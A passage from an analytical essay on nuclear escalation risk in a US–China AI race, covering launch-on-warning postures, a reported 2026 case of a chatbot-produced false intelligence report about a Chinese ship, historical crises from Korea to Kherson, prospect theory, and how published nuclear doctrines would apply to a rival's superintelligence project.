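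Russia relies more on land-based missiles than the United States does, and it is more open about launch on warning. In October 2018 President Putin said that Russia would use nuclear weapons once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were on their way to Russian territory. But Russia lost the last of its older early-warning satellites in 2014 and did not launch the first replacement until late 2015. In the meantime it depended on ground radars, which detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon and so give much less warning. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

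China traditionally did neither. It stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, had little early warning, and planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. That is changing. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, says China probably made progress in 2024 toward an "early warning counterstrike," which is much the same as launch on warning. It also says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession, as a launch on warning would require. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

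According to the same report, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch, and a warning can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. That leaves about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide and fire if the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, or only about 11 if a submarine fires from closer and the missile takes 15.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A 2013 textbook by Chinese military scholars argues that firing after an enemy launch but before the explosion would keep that promise. This is true only if the enemy launch is real. The Pentagon has reasons to stress the danger from a rival, but photographs of the silos are public, and missiles in silos are much more useful to a state that plans to fire them before they are hit.

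China is therefore learning to launch on warning while it trails the United States in AI. The Soviet satellites that gave Petrov the false alarm had been in service for only about a year, and a new warning system is likely to have faults its operators have not found yet. Even with a better warning system, China could be in more danger from false alarms than before, because its leaders used to be able to ignore them.

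### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI could also raise leaders' estimate of p by giving them false intelligence. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that this nearly caused a clash between the United States and China that spring, during the American war with Iran. An intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, two of CNN's sources said that armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and two others said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials checked the report and found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to study the ship's cargo. The chatbot had combined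 public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) adds that the analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format that commanders are used to trusting. One source told CNN that the report was entirely false and "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

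The account relies on anonymous sources, and boarding a ship is far less serious than nuclear war, but RYAN had weaknesses similar to those it describes. KGB officers in London passed on alarming claims they did not believe, and the claims became official intelligence in Moscow. A chatbot can produce a plausible report much faster than those officers could, and the officer who receives it may not know that no person checked its central claim.

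Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that people worried about AI escaping human control paid little attention to an error made under direct human supervision. Three Democratic senators, however, asked for investigations into the ship incident and an American strike in Iran that had reportedly relied on outdated map data, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also asked whether there had been other undisclosed failures.

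The officials who stopped the boarding had time to look at the evidence again. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI will leave commanders less time for judgement, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own. The American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are all adding AI to their nuclear command systems. Even if a human makes the final launch decision, as several governments have promised, a false report could reach that person days before an alarm and make the alarm much easier to believe.

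## Nuclear-armed states facing defeat or collapse

Soviet leaders in 1983 worried about a shift in power that was still years away. In four other cases, a nuclear-armed state was already losing something it valued greatly but did not use a nuclear weapon: the United States in Korea in 1950, Israel in 1973, the Soviet Union from 1989 to 1991, and Russia in 2022.

### Korea, 1950 to 1951

In late November 1950, the American-led United Nations forces in Korea seemed close to victory when China attacked with a large army. Within six weeks the UN forces had retreated down the peninsula and lost Seoul, and officials in Washington were discussing whether to leave Korea altogether.

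On 30 November a reporter asked President Truman whether the steps he might take included the atomic bomb. He said they included "every weapon that we have" and that the bomb's use had always been under active consideration. He added that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons, which sounded as if General Douglas MacArthur could decide whether to use them. The transcript from the Truman Library (1950) includes the White House's correction later that day that only the president could authorize the bomb's use and that he had not done so.

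The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was alarmed enough to fly to Washington within days. Americans disagreed about using the bomb. MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, told reporters that it would not be needed, according to The Charlotte News (1950), though he had also played down the signs that China would attack. Senator Owen Brewster wanted to use it on Chinese troop concentrations. MacArthur said after the war that he'd had a plan to drop 30 to 50 bombs, according to a caption to AP's *US Korea The Nuclear Option*.

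In April 1951 Truman sent nine atomic bombs to the Pacific, in case China or the Soviet Union widened the Korean War. By then the UN army had retaken Seoul with conventional weapons. The war ended in 1953 close to the line where it had started.

In the statement he read on 30 November, Truman said the United States was fighting in Korea for "our own national security and survival". His government was soon considering evacuating Korea, so it evidently did not believe that American survival was literally at stake. The leaders of a lagging state might also describe a rival's AI as a threat to survival long before they were ready to act on that belief.

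### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, before it had called up most of its reserves. By the next day Egypt had about 850 tanks across the Suez Canal, and Syria held more than half of the Golan Heights, just above Israeli towns. Defence minister Moshe Dayan came back from the front talking about the fall of the "third Temple", meaning the state of Israel.

At the end of a meeting that afternoon, Dayan asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to let the head of the atomic energy commission prepare a possible demonstration of Israel's nuclear capability. Two ministers, Yisrael Galili and Yigal Allon, objected, and Meir refused. This is the best-supported part of the nuclear story. The main source is Galili's aide, Arnan Azaryahu, who was not in the room but heard about it from Galili. He gave his account in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Arnan "Sini" Azaryahu*.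 Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, quotes an earlier interview in which Azaryahu said that the two ministers called the idea madness and thought Israel would win with what it had. Galili's own notes support the story. In them, he wondered whether Dayan had gone mad, according to Ynetnews' *If that doesn't help, resort to extreme measures*.

It is less certain whether Israel readied any missiles in those first days. Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, think it probably did, as a precaution rather than as a signal. They rely mainly on William Quandt, a White House official who remembered an intelligence report that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert. They could not find the report, and the defense secretary at the time did not remember it. Raz thinks Quandt confused the dates. Around 17 October,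 after learning that Egypt's Scud missiles might have nuclear warheads, Israel's chief of staff ordered Jericho missiles into the open so that Soviet satellites would see them. Raz may be right, but Quandt remembered an electronic intercept, which fits poorly with a display meant for satellite cameras.

The more dramatic stories came later and relied on unnamed sources. In 1976 *Time* magazine reported that Meir had let Dayan assemble 13 bombs. In 1991 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that Israel had armed its missiles and used them to blackmail the United States into sending weapons. Colby and colleagues found no documents supporting the blackmail story, and participants from both countries denied it. Hersh also described an American KH-11 satellite photographing the launchers during the war, but the first KH-11 did not fly until December 1976.

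Ynetnews has revived a version of the blackmail story. Late on 12 October, the Israeli ambassador took a secret cable to a meeting with Henry Kissinger. Within an hour after the meeting, Kissinger told him that the obstacles to an American airlift were gone. The cable is missing from Israel's archives, and its text has never been made public. The Soviet Union was already flying weapons to the Arab side and a ceasefire effort had failed, which is enough to explain Kissinger's change of mind, although the timing of the meeting is suggestive.

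American officials thought Israel would use nuclear weapons only as a last resort and was not yet close to that point. They were right. Israel stopped the Syrian advance within days and later crossed the canal itself, and the fighting ended in late October.

Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wanted to retake some land and force negotiations, not conquer Israel. He reportedly said later that he had not intended to go further because "he knew what Israel had". On 7 October 1973, Israeli leaders did not know his aims were limited. A state that leads in AI might have similarly limited aims, and its rival's cabinet might also be unable to tell.

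The Jericho display was meant to frighten Egypt, but it may also have drawn the Soviet Union further into the crisis. Ynetnews reports that the Soviets took it for preparation to attack and ordered a missile brigade near Kyiv to prepare 12 missiles for launch at Israel. This is a single account of a very secret episode and may not be accurate.

### The Soviet Union, 1989 to 1991

The Soviet Union lost far more than the other three. In about two years it lost its allied governments in Eastern Europe, accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and broke up into 15 countries. It still had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads, but Mikhail Gorbachev made no nuclear threats to stop any of this. In 1991 he signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons and matched an American offer to withdraw many short-range ones.

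Western governments worried mostly about who controlled the arsenal. In August 1991 hard-line officials held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea for three days and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear command system. That December Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary, said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, they could lose as many as 250. Gorbachev resigned on 25 December and handed control of the arsenal to Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president. By 1996 Russia had collected all the warheads left in the other former Soviet republics.

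Gorbachev's personality was part of the reason for this restraint, but the hard-liners who sent tanks into Moscow did not threaten to use nuclear weapons either. Nuclear weapons could not have kept Lithuania in the union or restored communist rule in Poland, and no foreign army was invading. The arsenal also made retreat safer, because the Soviet Union could give up its buffer in Eastern Europe without fearing an attack through it. A lagging state that expected to lose its influence but keep its deterrent would have similar reasons for restraint.

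### Russia, autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine drove Russian troops out of most of the Kharkiv region and threatened a large Russian force at Kherson, which had the Dnipro River behind it. On 30 September President Putin announced that Russia had annexed Kherson and three other regions. Russian officials then talked more about nuclear weapons throughout October. They probably did so to push Ukraine into negotiations and weaken Western support for it, according to an Institute for the Study of War (ISW) assessment reported by the Kyiv Independent.

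The best-known American estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine is 50 percent, but it was conditional. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, says the estimate applied if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. Earlier estimates had been 5 to 10 percent. Sanger's *Biden's Armageddon Moment* gives a different condition. It says the CIA thought the chance might be 50 percent or higher if Ukraine broke through the Russian lines and looked as if it might retake Crimea. A summary of Kühn (2026), *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*, repeats the figure without any condition, which makes it much more alarming.

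US officials told CNN that the risk of nuclear use was perhaps the highest since the invasion began, but that nuclear use was still not probable (*US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon*). President Biden spoke publicly of "Armageddon" on 6 October, but AP's *Biden's 'Armageddon' talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* reported that officials had no evidence of imminent plans for a strike. Two weeks later, *U.S. Sees Opportunity for Ukraine to Capitalize on Russian Weakness* (Barnes, 2022) reported that officials saw little chance of a widespread Russian collapse.

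These statements are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10 percent chance of Ukraine trapping the troops, and that the chance of nuclear use was 50 percent if it did and 5 percent if it did not. The overall chance of nuclear use would then have been 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent.

American officials feared that Putin might see a disaster at Kherson as a threat to the Russian state, because he had just told Russians that the city was part of their country, according to ABC 17 News' *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*. The fear was also based partly on secret information, as the CIA's director said in 2024. But a former Ukrainian intelligence chief thinks Russia staged the signals, according to Euromaidan Press' *Former spy boss* (2025). Even a bluff could have helped Russia if it made Western governments slower to send weapons.

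On 27 October 2022 Putin said that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. On 2 November his foreign ministry said that nobody could win a nuclear war, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 6* (2022) notes. A week later Russia announced its withdrawal from Kherson, a regional capital it had annexed six weeks before, and it got most of its troops back across the river.

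Levite and Perkovich (2022) had warned in *To Avert Armageddon, Push for a Cease-Fire in Ukraine* against forcing a cornered nuclear power into a complete and humiliating retreat. The retreat from Kherson was humiliating but far from complete, since Russia still held Crimea and much of eastern Ukraine. Ukraine never trapped the 30,000 troops, so nobody knows whether the 50 percent estimate was right. The episode shows that Putin would accept a painful loss when he had a way out. It is weaker evidence about what he would do without one, and Russia loosened its published conditions for nuclear use in 2024.

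### Whether declining powers fight

*Graceful Decline?*, by the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, disputes the common view that a declining great power has few options short of preventive war. The Belfer Center's summary of their results, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of economic output and stayed at the lower rank for at least five years. In 11 to 15 of them, the declining power retrenched by cutting military spending, relying more on allies or giving up commitments. War broke out around the time of the change in ranking in only one to four cases. States that fell faster retrenched more, and declining powers were 26 percent less likely than other great powers to start a dispute.

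Other scholars find decline much more dangerous. Copeland argues that it is the main cause of major war, and Graham Allison counts 12 wars in 16 cases where a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Allison's count differs so much from MacDonald and Parent's partly because he selected serious rivalries, many of them from centuries ago, while they included every lasting fall in economic rank, even when the countries had little to fight about. An AI race between the United States and China would be more like Allison's cases. But neither of his two cases that began after 1945 led to war, and nuclear weapons are a plausible reason.

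Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, mostly agrees with MacDonald and Parent but objects to their use of economic output, and would look instead for times when a country's leaders believed it was declining. MacDonald and Parent's data leave out Germany's fear of Russia's growing power in 1914, which helped cause the First World War. A government could likewise be terrified of a rival's AI system years before the system affected economic rankings. Defense One (2018) adds that losing first place may differ from falling from third to fourth.

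Even a perfect list of past declines would be a limited guide here, because a state that retrenches gives up some things now in order to recover later, and leaders who thought a rival's lead was permanent would have no hope of recovering. Six of the 15 retrenching states did recover their rank.

### Prospect theory

Psychologists have another reason to expect desperate behaviour. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They tend to avoid risks when they could gain and take risks when they face a loss. In one experiment, 80 percent of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble, although it was worse on average. (The money was hypothetical.)

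The effect on the earlier calculation is small. If leaders take independence as their reference point, subjugation is a loss of 1 and general war a loss of 3. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to later experiments, a loss three times as large feels only about 2.6 times as bad. With a one-in-ten chance of war and a one-in-two chance of failure, leaders would then act if they thought the chance of subjugation was above 48 percent, instead of 55 percent. Loss aversion, the finding that losses hurt about twice as much as equal gains please, makes no difference because the calculation contains no gains.

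People also give small probabilities too much weight. On the same estimates, they treat a 10 percent chance of a loss as if it were about 17 percent, which would make leaders more afraid of nuclear war. Prospect theory therefore predicts a gamble most clearly when the loss from waiting looks certain. It also cannot explain why people facing the same loss disagree. On 7 October, Dayan, Galili and Allon heard the same bad news, but only Dayan wanted to prepare a nuclear demonstration.

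### How much four cases can show

Four cases without nuclear use are weak evidence that such crises are safe. The chance of getting through all four would have been 32 percent if each had carried a one-in-four chance of nuclear use, and 6 percent if each had carried a one-in-two chance. These figures hold only if the cases were independent and equally dangerous, which they were not. Preble and Ruiz criticize advocates of nuclear superiority for treating past crises as interchangeable data points, and the same criticism applies to anyone who counts those crises as proof of restraint.

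No one in these cases faced a loss that was certain to be total. The United States could leave Korea, Russia could leave Kherson, and Israel could still mobilize its reserves. Most Soviet leaders could expect to keep living in an unconquered country.

The record also includes no nuclear-armed state that was overrun by an enemy, probably in part because enemies limit their attacks, as Sadat did. Evidence about total defeat therefore has to come from states without nuclear weapons. A leader who expects to lose everything may give a terrible order, but his subordinates may not carry it out. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power stations, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked with local officials to prevent much of it.

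Of the four cases, Israel in October 1973 most resembles a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. It is the only case in which a senior leader seems to have believed that his state was about to end, and he had only hours to judge his enemies' aims. His first idea was a nuclear demonstration to make the other side stop, which a lagging state might also consider.

These cases still differ from an AI crisis in important ways. Israel's enemies had already invaded, whereas a rival training an AI system would not have attacked anyone. The Soviet Union had not been invaded either, but Gorbachev did not expect the West to conquer it. Egypt and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so Dayan's demonstration carried less risk of nuclear retaliation than one aimed at the United States or China would. Galili and Allon could also tell Meir that the army would win without it, while ministers arguing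 for restraint in an AI crisis might be unable to promise that their country would prevail.

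## What nuclear doctrines allow against non-nuclear threats

Most nuclear-armed states have a declaratory policy, a public statement of when they would use nuclear weapons. The exception is Israel, which doesn't admit to having any. No government names a rival's progress in AI as a reason to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, Russia's published policy gave Putin no clear grounds for using them to save his troops at Kherson. He changed the policy in 2024.

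Whether a policy would permit nuclear use in an AI crisis depends on what the rival has done. The rival might train a superintelligent system and do nothing hostile. Its AI might penetrate the other state's nuclear command networks. Or the rival might bomb or sabotage the other state's data centers.

### Russia's conditions

Russia has published an unusually detailed list. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the English text of a decree that Putin issued on 19 November of that year. Under paragraph 19, Russia could use nuclear weapons in five situations:

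- Russia receives reliable data that an enemy has launched ballistic missiles at it or its allies.
- An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad.
- An enemy takes action affecting government or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.
- An enemy commits aggression against Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons, creating a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
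- Russia receives reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border.

None of these commits Russia to anything, because the president makes the decision.

Paragraph 15 is a separate list of ten "military risks" that Russia's nuclear forces exist to counter. It includes things a rival merely owns or builds, such as missile defences, hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons and weapons in space. AI is not on the list, although a missile defence designed with AI's help would be. These risks could grow into threats of aggression, but they are not conditions for nuclear use. Russian officials therefore considered rivals' new technology when drafting the decree and left it out of those conditions, which is stronger evidence that such technology alone does not meet them than if the decree had never mentioned technology.

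### From existence to sovereignty

Under its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". In a 2024 decree, Putin changed this condition to a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Grajewski (2024), in *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, illustrates the difference with Ukraine's incursion into Kursk, a Russian border region. Losing Kursk would not threaten the Russian state's existence, but it could meet the new condition. The decree does not define "critical", and Савенко (2026), in *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия*, points out that it specifies no scale of damage or number of incidents that would make a threat critical.

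Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly* compares the 2020 doctrine with the new one line by line. The new version adds the condition about mass air attack and the protection of Belarus and of Russian forces abroad. It treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which was plainly a warning to Ukraine's suppliers. It also drops the word "exclusively" from the 2020 description of nuclear weapons as a means of deterrence.

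The threshold may have moved less than the published texts suggest. Until 2020 Russia kept its detailed nuclear policy documents secret, and Grajewski cites a Security Council source who said the 2010 version already named the loss of sovereignty and territorial integrity as the main condition for nuclear use. Russia also has two published thresholds in force at once. Its broader military doctrine from 2014 keeps the old wording about the state's existence, and a deputy foreign minister has indicated that this doctrine ranks above the newer document.

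Grajewski writes that Russia now understands sovereignty to include regime stability, economic autonomy and control over information at home. A rival with superintelligence might threaten all of these. But the condition is met only if the enemy commits aggression with conventional weapons and this creates a critical threat. Putin loosened the second requirement in 2024 but kept the first. Even if a Russian president thought an American AI system would end Russia's independence, the condition would not be met unless the United States attacked.

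### The clause on nuclear infrastructure

The condition about infrastructure matters most for AI, and translators disagree about its wording. The ministry's English version refers to "actions by an adversary affecting" the infrastructure. *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an unofficial translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College, uses "a strike" instead. The Russian word, *vozdeystviye*, ordinarily means influence or effect, so the ministry's version is closer. It also covers a computer intrusion much more easily than "strike" does.

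The ministry's wording covers an enemy that affects infrastructure without damaging it, provided the infrastructure is important enough that losing it would disrupt a nuclear response. The clause also doesn't require conventional weapons or a critical threat to sovereignty.

Ukraine has arguably met this condition already. In May 2024, when Russia's 2020 policy was in force with the same clause, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Russian strategic bombers at their bases. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons either time. Russian officials may have judged that the condition was not met because enough of their warning system and nuclear force survived, or they may have thought it was met but seen no advantage in using nuclear weapons.

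### The United States

The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" but said these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples included attacks on civilians or infrastructure, on nuclear forces, and on the systems that command them or warn of an attack. The Biden administration's 2022 review was more restrictive. It called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental purpose" of American nuclear weapons, as Kimball (2024) notes in *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, and limited their role against other threats to a "narrow range" of attacks with grave, strategic-level consequences.

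The second Trump administration does not plan a new posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that the declaratory policy from Trump's first term was "very good" (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Colby and the head of US Strategic Command said the policy would stay the same while the Pentagon reviewed its nuclear strategy. They reaffirmed that the United States might use nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack (Arms Control Association, 2026). Officials seem to prefer the broader wording of 2018, but both versions require an attack.

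### Britain and France

Britain says it would use nuclear weapons only in an extreme case, to defend itself or its NATO allies, and it is deliberately vague about the details. It promises not to use them against states without nuclear weapons that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it may reconsider this promise if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", make it necessary, according to the British text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' collection of official statements, *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026).

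This British reservation comes closer to covering AI than any other official wording, and a superintelligent system could plausibly qualify. But Britain made the promise only to non-nuclear states, so reconsidering it would change nothing for the United States, Russia or China. The 2018 American review had a similar reservation about new technologies, also attached to a promise to non-nuclear states.

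France threatens a nuclear response to any state's aggression against its vital interests, "regardless of its source or form". Only the president decides what those interests are. In a March 2026 speech, President Emmanuel Macron said France's red lines "are not clear. They cannot be." He also announced a larger arsenal and closer nuclear cooperation with European allies, but kept the basic doctrine, including the option of a single warning strike.

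France's 2025 strategic review addresses the fear that a rival's technology could disarm the country. It gives protection against unexpected breakthroughs in submarine detection and missile defence as one reason for keeping nuclear missiles on both submarines and aircraft. Having both gives France a second way to retaliate if a breakthrough undermines one. The review also rules out using nuclear weapons for coercion or to consolidate a military advantage.

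### China and India

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances". It made the promise when it tested its first bomb in 1964, and repeated it in its 2019 defence white paper and in an arms control paper of November 2025. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to a cyberattack, conventional bombing or a rival's AI research.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese officers have considered exceptions. A 2004 textbook for the missile force discussed making nuclear threats during a conventional war, for example if an enemy threatened to bomb nuclear power stations or large dams. In 2005 the Chinese general Zhu Chenghu told reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked Chinese territory with precision weapons. The Chinese government said he was speaking for himself. The Pentagon judged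 in its 2024 report on the Chinese military that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack endangered its nuclear forces or their command system.

A textbook does not establish what China's leaders would decide, and the Pentagon has reasons to assume the worst. China's conduct in 1969 is some evidence that it would keep its no-first-use promise, since Mao expected a Soviet attack and still did not threaten to strike first. But China then had too few nuclear weapons to gain anything by striking first, and it now has hundreds.

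Under its 2003 policy, India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces, with an exception for a major biological or chemical attack. The exception does not cover cyberattacks or any other new technology. In 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that the country had kept strictly to no first use but that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances.

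### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan has never published a full doctrine, and it refuses to pledge no first use because it fears losing a conventional war with India. The best-known account of its conditions comes from Khalid Kidwai, then the general in charge of its nuclear planning, in an interview that two Italian physicists published in 2002. He said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or caused large-scale political unrest inside the country. A state could do the last two without using military force. However, Kidwai was describing only threats from India that endangered Pakistan's existence.

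North Korea's law on nuclear forces, passed in September 2022, is broader still. It permits nuclear use against a non-nuclear attack on the country's leaders or nuclear command, or a devastating attack on important strategic targets, even if North Korea only judges the attack to be imminent. It also permits nuclear use in any other catastrophic crisis that threatens the state's existence and leaves no alternative. If an attack endangers the command system, the law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike. North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) lists stronger authority for Kim Jong Un over the nuclear forces among the main changes.

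| Country | First use | Stated triggers other than nuclear attack | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Possible | Other weapons of mass destruction; missile launch; action against nuclear-response infrastructure; conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territory; mass air attack | 2024 |
| United States | Possible | Extreme circumstances, including non-nuclear strategic attack | 2018 and 2022; reaffirmed August 2026 |
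| France | Possible | Any state's aggression against vital interests, which France does not define | 2025; speech in March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Possible | Extreme circumstances of self-defence, including defence of NATO allies | 2025 |
| China | Ruled out | None | 2019 and 2025 |
| India | Ruled out, with one exception | Major biological or chemical attack | 2003 |
| Pakistan | Possible | Loss of much territory or of much of its forces; economic strangulation; internal destabilization (all by India) | Interview published in 2002 |
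| North Korea | Possible | Attack on leaders, command or strategic targets, including one it judges imminent; need to control the course of a war; other existential crisis | 2022 |

### If a rival only trains a superintelligent system

None of the American, Russian, Chinese, British, French or Indian doctrines allows a government to use nuclear weapons because a rival has trained an AI system on its own territory. Their triggers all involve an attack or aggression. There is a legal reason to write them this way, since the United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defence against armed attack. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The British and French governments use almost the same phrase.

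North Korea is the clearest exception. If Kim Jong Un believed that an American superintelligence would destroy his state, he could invoke the clause on catastrophic crises as written. Pakistan's condition about internal unrest might cover a subversion campaign run by an Indian AI system, although India would then be doing more than training it.

Most other nuclear states' doctrines do not explicitly permit a nuclear strike on an AI project, but they do not forbid one either. Only China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States, Britain and France make firm promises only to states without nuclear weapons, so those promises would not protect a nuclear-armed rival with a frightening AI project. An American president who wanted to launch a nuclear strike on such a project would have to explain why a training run counted as an extreme circumstance, but would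 not be breaking a promise to the rival.

The table shows how the published texts apply to each event. "Not covered" means the text gives no grounds for nuclear use, while "ruled out" means the government has promised not to use nuclear weapons in that case.

| Country | Rival only trains a system | Rival's AI penetrates nuclear command | Rival attacks data centers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Not covered | Covered, on the ministry's wording | Covered if it is a mass air attack or critically threatens sovereignty |
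| United States | Not covered | Covered if it counts as a strategic attack | Covered if the effects are strategic |
| France | Not covered | Possibly, if the president sees a threat to vital interests | Possibly, on the same basis |
| United Kingdom | Not covered | Possibly, as extreme self-defence | Only in an extreme case |
| China | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| India | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
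| Pakistan | Not covered | Unclear | Only if it cripples the economy or the armed forces |
| North Korea | Possibly, as an existential crisis | Covered if leaders call it an attack | Covered if leaders call it a devastating strategic attack |

### If a rival's AI penetrates the command network

The Russian, American and North Korean doctrines come close to covering a rival's approach to decisive AI advantage, since all three allow a nuclear response to attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The French and British doctrines leave the decision to their leaders, who would see few threats as more serious. If China and India kept their no-first-use pledges, they would have to wait for a nuclear explosion before using nuclear weapons.

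It can be hard to tell what counts as an attack. Intruders may enter a command network only to read messages, or they may plant software that could block a launch order, and the officers who discover them will probably not know which. Copying a file arguably doesn't "affect" anything in the sense used in Russian doctrine, but a general who finds foreign code in a command bunker is unlikely to rely much on that distinction. American governments have usually treated spying and attack differently, but a president might not feel bound by that practice after finding an intruder in the early-warning system.

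An AI race would make such discoveries more likely, because the leading state would want to know whether its rival was preparing to act, and AI would give it better tools for breaking in. Discovering an intrusion could give the lagging state a justification for nuclear threats that the training of the AI system had not provided. Russia's leaders could say, with some support from their published policy, that they were responding to an intrusion, even if they were really afraid of the rival's AI lead.

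### If a rival attacks the data centers

A rival that bombed Russian data centers with a large wave of aircraft, missiles or drones would meet the condition on mass air attack once the weapons crossed the border, regardless of what they hit or how much damage they did. A few cruise missiles would probably not be enough, so Russia would have to argue that losing the data centers critically threatened its sovereignty. Unless the data center also supported nuclear command, malware that ruined a training run would be even harder to fit under either condition, because nothing would cross the border by air and most people would not call malware a conventional weapon.

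In the American case, whether an attack on data centers counted as strategic would depend largely on what else they did. An attack on one that only trained models would cause expensive damage but would be hard to describe as strategic. If it also supported payment systems, hospitals and military logistics, the attack could look much more like the attacks on infrastructure described in the 2018 review. Data centers often serve many customers, and an attacker might not know which services would fail.

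These doctrines favour whichever state is ahead in AI. Neither Russia nor China has a published basis for using nuclear weapons to stop an American training run. If either attacked the data centers involved, the United States could at least argue that its own conditions for nuclear use were met. A government that expected to lose its independence would probably find this distinction between research and attack unconvincing, and would have a strong motive to redefine "attack" to include the research.

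### Whether leaders would keep to the text

Podvig (2026) argues in *The limits of nuclear threats* that Russia's doctrine restrained it in 2022. After foreign governments objected to its nuclear threats, Russian officials began citing the doctrine's published conditions to show that they had no plans to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Those conditions required a threat to the state's existence. Russia could not credibly claim such a threat, because it had started the war and could end the danger by withdrawing. In early November Russia stated officially that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation", and later that month the G20 countries declared nuclear threats inadmissible.

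On this view, a published text helps other countries judge whether a threat is justified, which makes an unjustified threat more damaging to the state that makes it. A state lagging in AI would have to explain to China, India, Brazil and its trading partners why it was threatening nuclear war over a rival's research, and it could not point to an attack as the reason.

Grajewski is much more sceptical, and doubts that Putin would consult the document before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. She thinks it serves mainly to manipulate other governments by making them wonder which actions might provoke Russia. In comments collected by Russia Matters, William Alberque, a former arms control official at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, read the 2024 text to mean that Russia will use nuclear weapons whenever the president decides to. American intelligence agencies evidently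 did not treat the conditions Russia had published by 2022 as binding, since that year they gave high odds of nuclear use if Russia suffered a disaster at Kherson, which those conditions did not cover.

As the sceptics would expect, Putin then changed Russia's policy. He announced the main changes on 25 September 2024 and issued the decree 55 days later. Paragraph 8 of the policy allows Russia to adjust it for external or internal reasons, and Putin did not need a vote in parliament. Any of the other governments could also rewrite its policy, although a Chinese leader would have to abandon the no-first-use promise that China has repeated since 1964.

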